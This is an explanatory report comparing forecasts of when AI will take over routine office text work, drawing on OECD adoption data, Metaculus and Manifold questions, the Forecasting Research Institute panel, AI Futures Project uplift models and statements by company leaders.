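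AI adoption trails capability partly because of the costs in the support-desk example, which fall unevenly across companies. The gap in adoption between companies with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025, according to OECD figures reported by Nairametrics. Many firms that have adopted AI use off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, and few have built it into how they produce goods and services.

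A firm may also gain nothing at first from saving time on one task. If a housing office drafts its letters in half the time but still waits three days for a repair team to confirm a date, tenants don't get their letters any sooner. The clerk has more spare time, but the office saves money only when somebody reorganises the work to use it. The OECD expects such reorganisation to take time. It estimates that AI adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, most of which has yet to appear in economic statistics.

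## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

No major forecasting site seems to have an open question about when AI will handle routine letters, summaries and records. Forecasters have instead predicted when related milestones will arrive, such as automated programming or AI that beats professionals at desk work in general. The closest question, on the play-money betting site Manifold, was *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. It covered Ngo's ten-minute tasks and resolved to "no" in January 2026. One convincing counterexample was enough for a "no", and the question's creator agreed that a ten-minute software change would count even if it depended on knowing one firm's code.

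### Odds on particular tasks

The Epoch AI writer who tried to hand over parts of the job in February 2026 also estimated when AI could do each part. Copying a finished article to the newsletter and website is clerical work that takes the writer two hours. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do it by the end of 2026 and an even chance by mid-2028. The writer expected AI to manage a specialist programming task sooner, with an even chance by late 2027 of rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, which would take a knowledgeable person several days.

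Writing an article from supplied data came last, though the writer finds it easier than building the web page. One reason is that AI companies stand to make more money from improving code than from improving writing. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. The companies also find it harder to measure improvement in writing than in code. These are one person's guesses about one job, but they come with a clear quality bar.

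In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, the replies and a food order that suits everyone's diet and the budget. She gave it a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests by then. She scored her forecasts that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI clearly still could not organise the wedding. It was unclear whether it could organise the party, and two AI models that helped with the scoring gave different answers.

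AI seemed able to handle each part of planning a child's party, but Cotra found no sign of anyone using it for the whole job. She thought this might take more set-up and expense than the party is worth. Across all her categories, AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but it was furthest ahead in mathematics and only about on schedule in logistics. Party planning is mostly short messages and lists, so this is weak evidence that clerical work may not keep up with mathematics.

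### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

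All three dates imply slower progress than METR has measured. METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and 3 hours 6 minutes once METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even if the horizon doubles only every 207 days, as it did from 2019 to early 2025. Most panellists probably answered before the Mythos result, but even starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in 2027 at that pace. The panel's forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, a range Mythos had already reached in May.

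The panel's AGI date is much later because the definition is far more demanding. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

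People often quote 2050 without the condition attached to it. Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the typical expert doesn't think AGI is more likely than not by then. The question also depends on what panellists will agree on, which could lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to revise one report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers criticised how it framed a question that depended on the panel's later judgement.

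### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a much-quoted question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, but none of its criteria involve office work. A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It must also score at least 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date because of the video game and the rule that one system must do everything.

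When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. By February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* was October 2027. It had moved to May 2027 by that July, and was June 2028 in June 2026. In late October 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. A quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think an existing system will turn out to qualify, and others may not have updated their answers.

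The same page gives 8 November 2030 for a stronger "general AI", which must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, so an AI could do all clerical correspondence and still fail that test.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) adds two methods to its earlier one, which was based on METR's time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

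In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, until about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody can measure well. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date until spring 2030.

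The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, having lowered the model's figures because he thought they were overconfident. All these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown wouldn't prove them wrong.

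All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He finds this reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his own numbers. But the group publicly checks its past predictions. It estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and concedes that it was wrong about how soon China would merge its AI projects and how much the public would care about AI.

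### Company leaders and a former employee

In an interview at Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, but also that it might take longer. MIT FutureTech quotes the first remark as a contrast to its own findings.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer in jobs such as law, accounting and marketing within 12 to 18 months, which means by some time between February and August 2027. Even Appalach AI's *Microsoft Says AI Replaces White-Collar Work in 18 Months* (2026), a blog post by a company with an interest in selling AI, says the prediction will look wrong in hindsight if people take it literally, because most office workers will still be at their desks. But that could be true even if AI had taken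 over most of their current tasks.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on like a new employee, and thought it plausible by about 2027. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, one trader said they had bet against it because replacing half of all knowledge workers could take years. Another pointed out that a system used only inside the company that built it would count.

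Amodei and Suleyman run businesses that benefit when customers and investors expect rapid progress. They also see models before the public does, so their views contain some information. But neither statement came with a published method or a test that would show whether it was right, so both statements are much less useful than the forecasts from the panel or the AI Futures Project.

### What each forecast requires

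| Forecast | Kind of work | Quality bar | Share of tasks | Capability or adoption | Would AI do most short text work by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | All mainly non-physical jobs | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 90% in every occupation | Capability | Yes |
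| Forecasting Research Institute: eight-hour tasks in 2030, 2028 or 2037 | Software | Passes METR's check | 80% | Capability | Silent |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI in September 2027 | Four set tests | Fixed scores | All four tests | Capability | Silent |
| Kokotajlo: automated coder around mid-2028 | Programming at an AI company | Worth more than all the human engineers | Programming as a whole | Capability | Silent |
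| Epoch AI: article moved between programs by mid-2028 | One two-hour clerical task | The writer would use the result | One task | Capability | Silent on most of it |
| Amodei: shortly after 2027 | Almost everything | Better than almost all humans | Almost all | Capability | Yes |
| Suleyman: by August 2027 | Office work at a computer | Full automation | Most | Unclear | Yes |
| Murphy and colleagues: AI assists in 18% of US work hours by 2030 | All jobs | Any assistance | Not stated | Adoption | Silent |

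Only three of the rows can be used to determine whether AI does most routine text work. AI that met the panel's AGI definition would outperform even very good clerks and receptionists at nearly all their non-physical tasks, but AI could take over routine text work decades earlier. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and also believe, without contradiction, that AI already drafts most ordinary letters well enough.

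The programming forecasts imply much less about when AI will handle office letters than they seem to. An automated coder might still lack information that a letter requires, such as which customer the firm has promised a late refund. But it would probably speed up AI research, and the resulting gains might then improve AI's office work.

### Disagreements about definition

The same superforecasters gave 2028 for eight-hour software tasks and 2047 for AGI. The dates are 19 years apart because they refer to different achievements, not because optimists and pessimists disagree.

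Adoption questions can differ just as much. Two Metaculus questions that opened on the same day in October 2024, each with about 20 forecasters, produced very different estimates for 2030 that could easily both come true. Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024) estimated that 84% of US remote workers would delegate tasks of more than an hour to AI at least three times a week. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) estimated that AI would replace 14% of current workers by doing their jobs from start to finish.

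Newer forecasts show a similar gap between using AI and losing jobs to it. In October 2026, the median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) were that 53% of US workers would use AI daily in 2030, but total employment would be only 0.7% lower than in 2025. The hub has forecasts for lawyers, software developers and sales representatives, but not for office clerks or customer service staff.

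### Disagreements about fact

Forecasters still disagree about whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that people strongly disagree about how far time horizons will accelerate, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to an automated coder. If most large projects are collections of smaller ones, an AI that could reliably do two weeks' work might manage almost any project by dividing it up and keeping good records. Cotra uses the example of planning a wedding to suggest otherwise. E-mailing a caterer is easy, but she expects poor reliability and judgement to do real damage over a project that size. This disagreement could move the expected date of AGI by decades, but it makes little difference to when AI will handle short tasks, such as a letter that takes ten minutes to write.

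Reliability matters more for office work. A contributor to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects many jobs, including some that need little education, to have a surprisingly long tail of tasks that AI takes a while to learn. Another thinks many jobs will still need a person for some part in 2030, however well AI does the rest. Suleyman's deadline leaves hardly any time for AI to learn these remaining tasks. His date also looks early on the MIT trend, where AI reaches 90% usable answers on 90-minute tasks only in September 2028, unless "most" means just over half.

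Forecasters also disagree about whether recent progress will continue. The expert panel's date for eight-hour software tasks makes sense only if progress slows a lot or METR's tests become too hard to interpret, and evidence from the first months of 2026 counted against that date. On freelance work, forecasters may have expected too much. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave about a 75% chance that AI would pass at least 20% of the freelance projects by the end of the year, but by the middle of the year the best score was 15.8%. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. If other forecasters have done the same, AI could keep beating their forecasts while making slower progress on work that is hard to specify.

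Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Better measurements of AI would therefore not settle every disagreement. Two economists could agree on the month when AI will be able to answer most of a firm's letters, but disagree by years about when the firm will let it. One forecaster on the Metaculus hub offers photo processing as a guide to that delay. The technology was already more or less obsolete in 2010, but the number of Americans working in photo processing took five years to halve.
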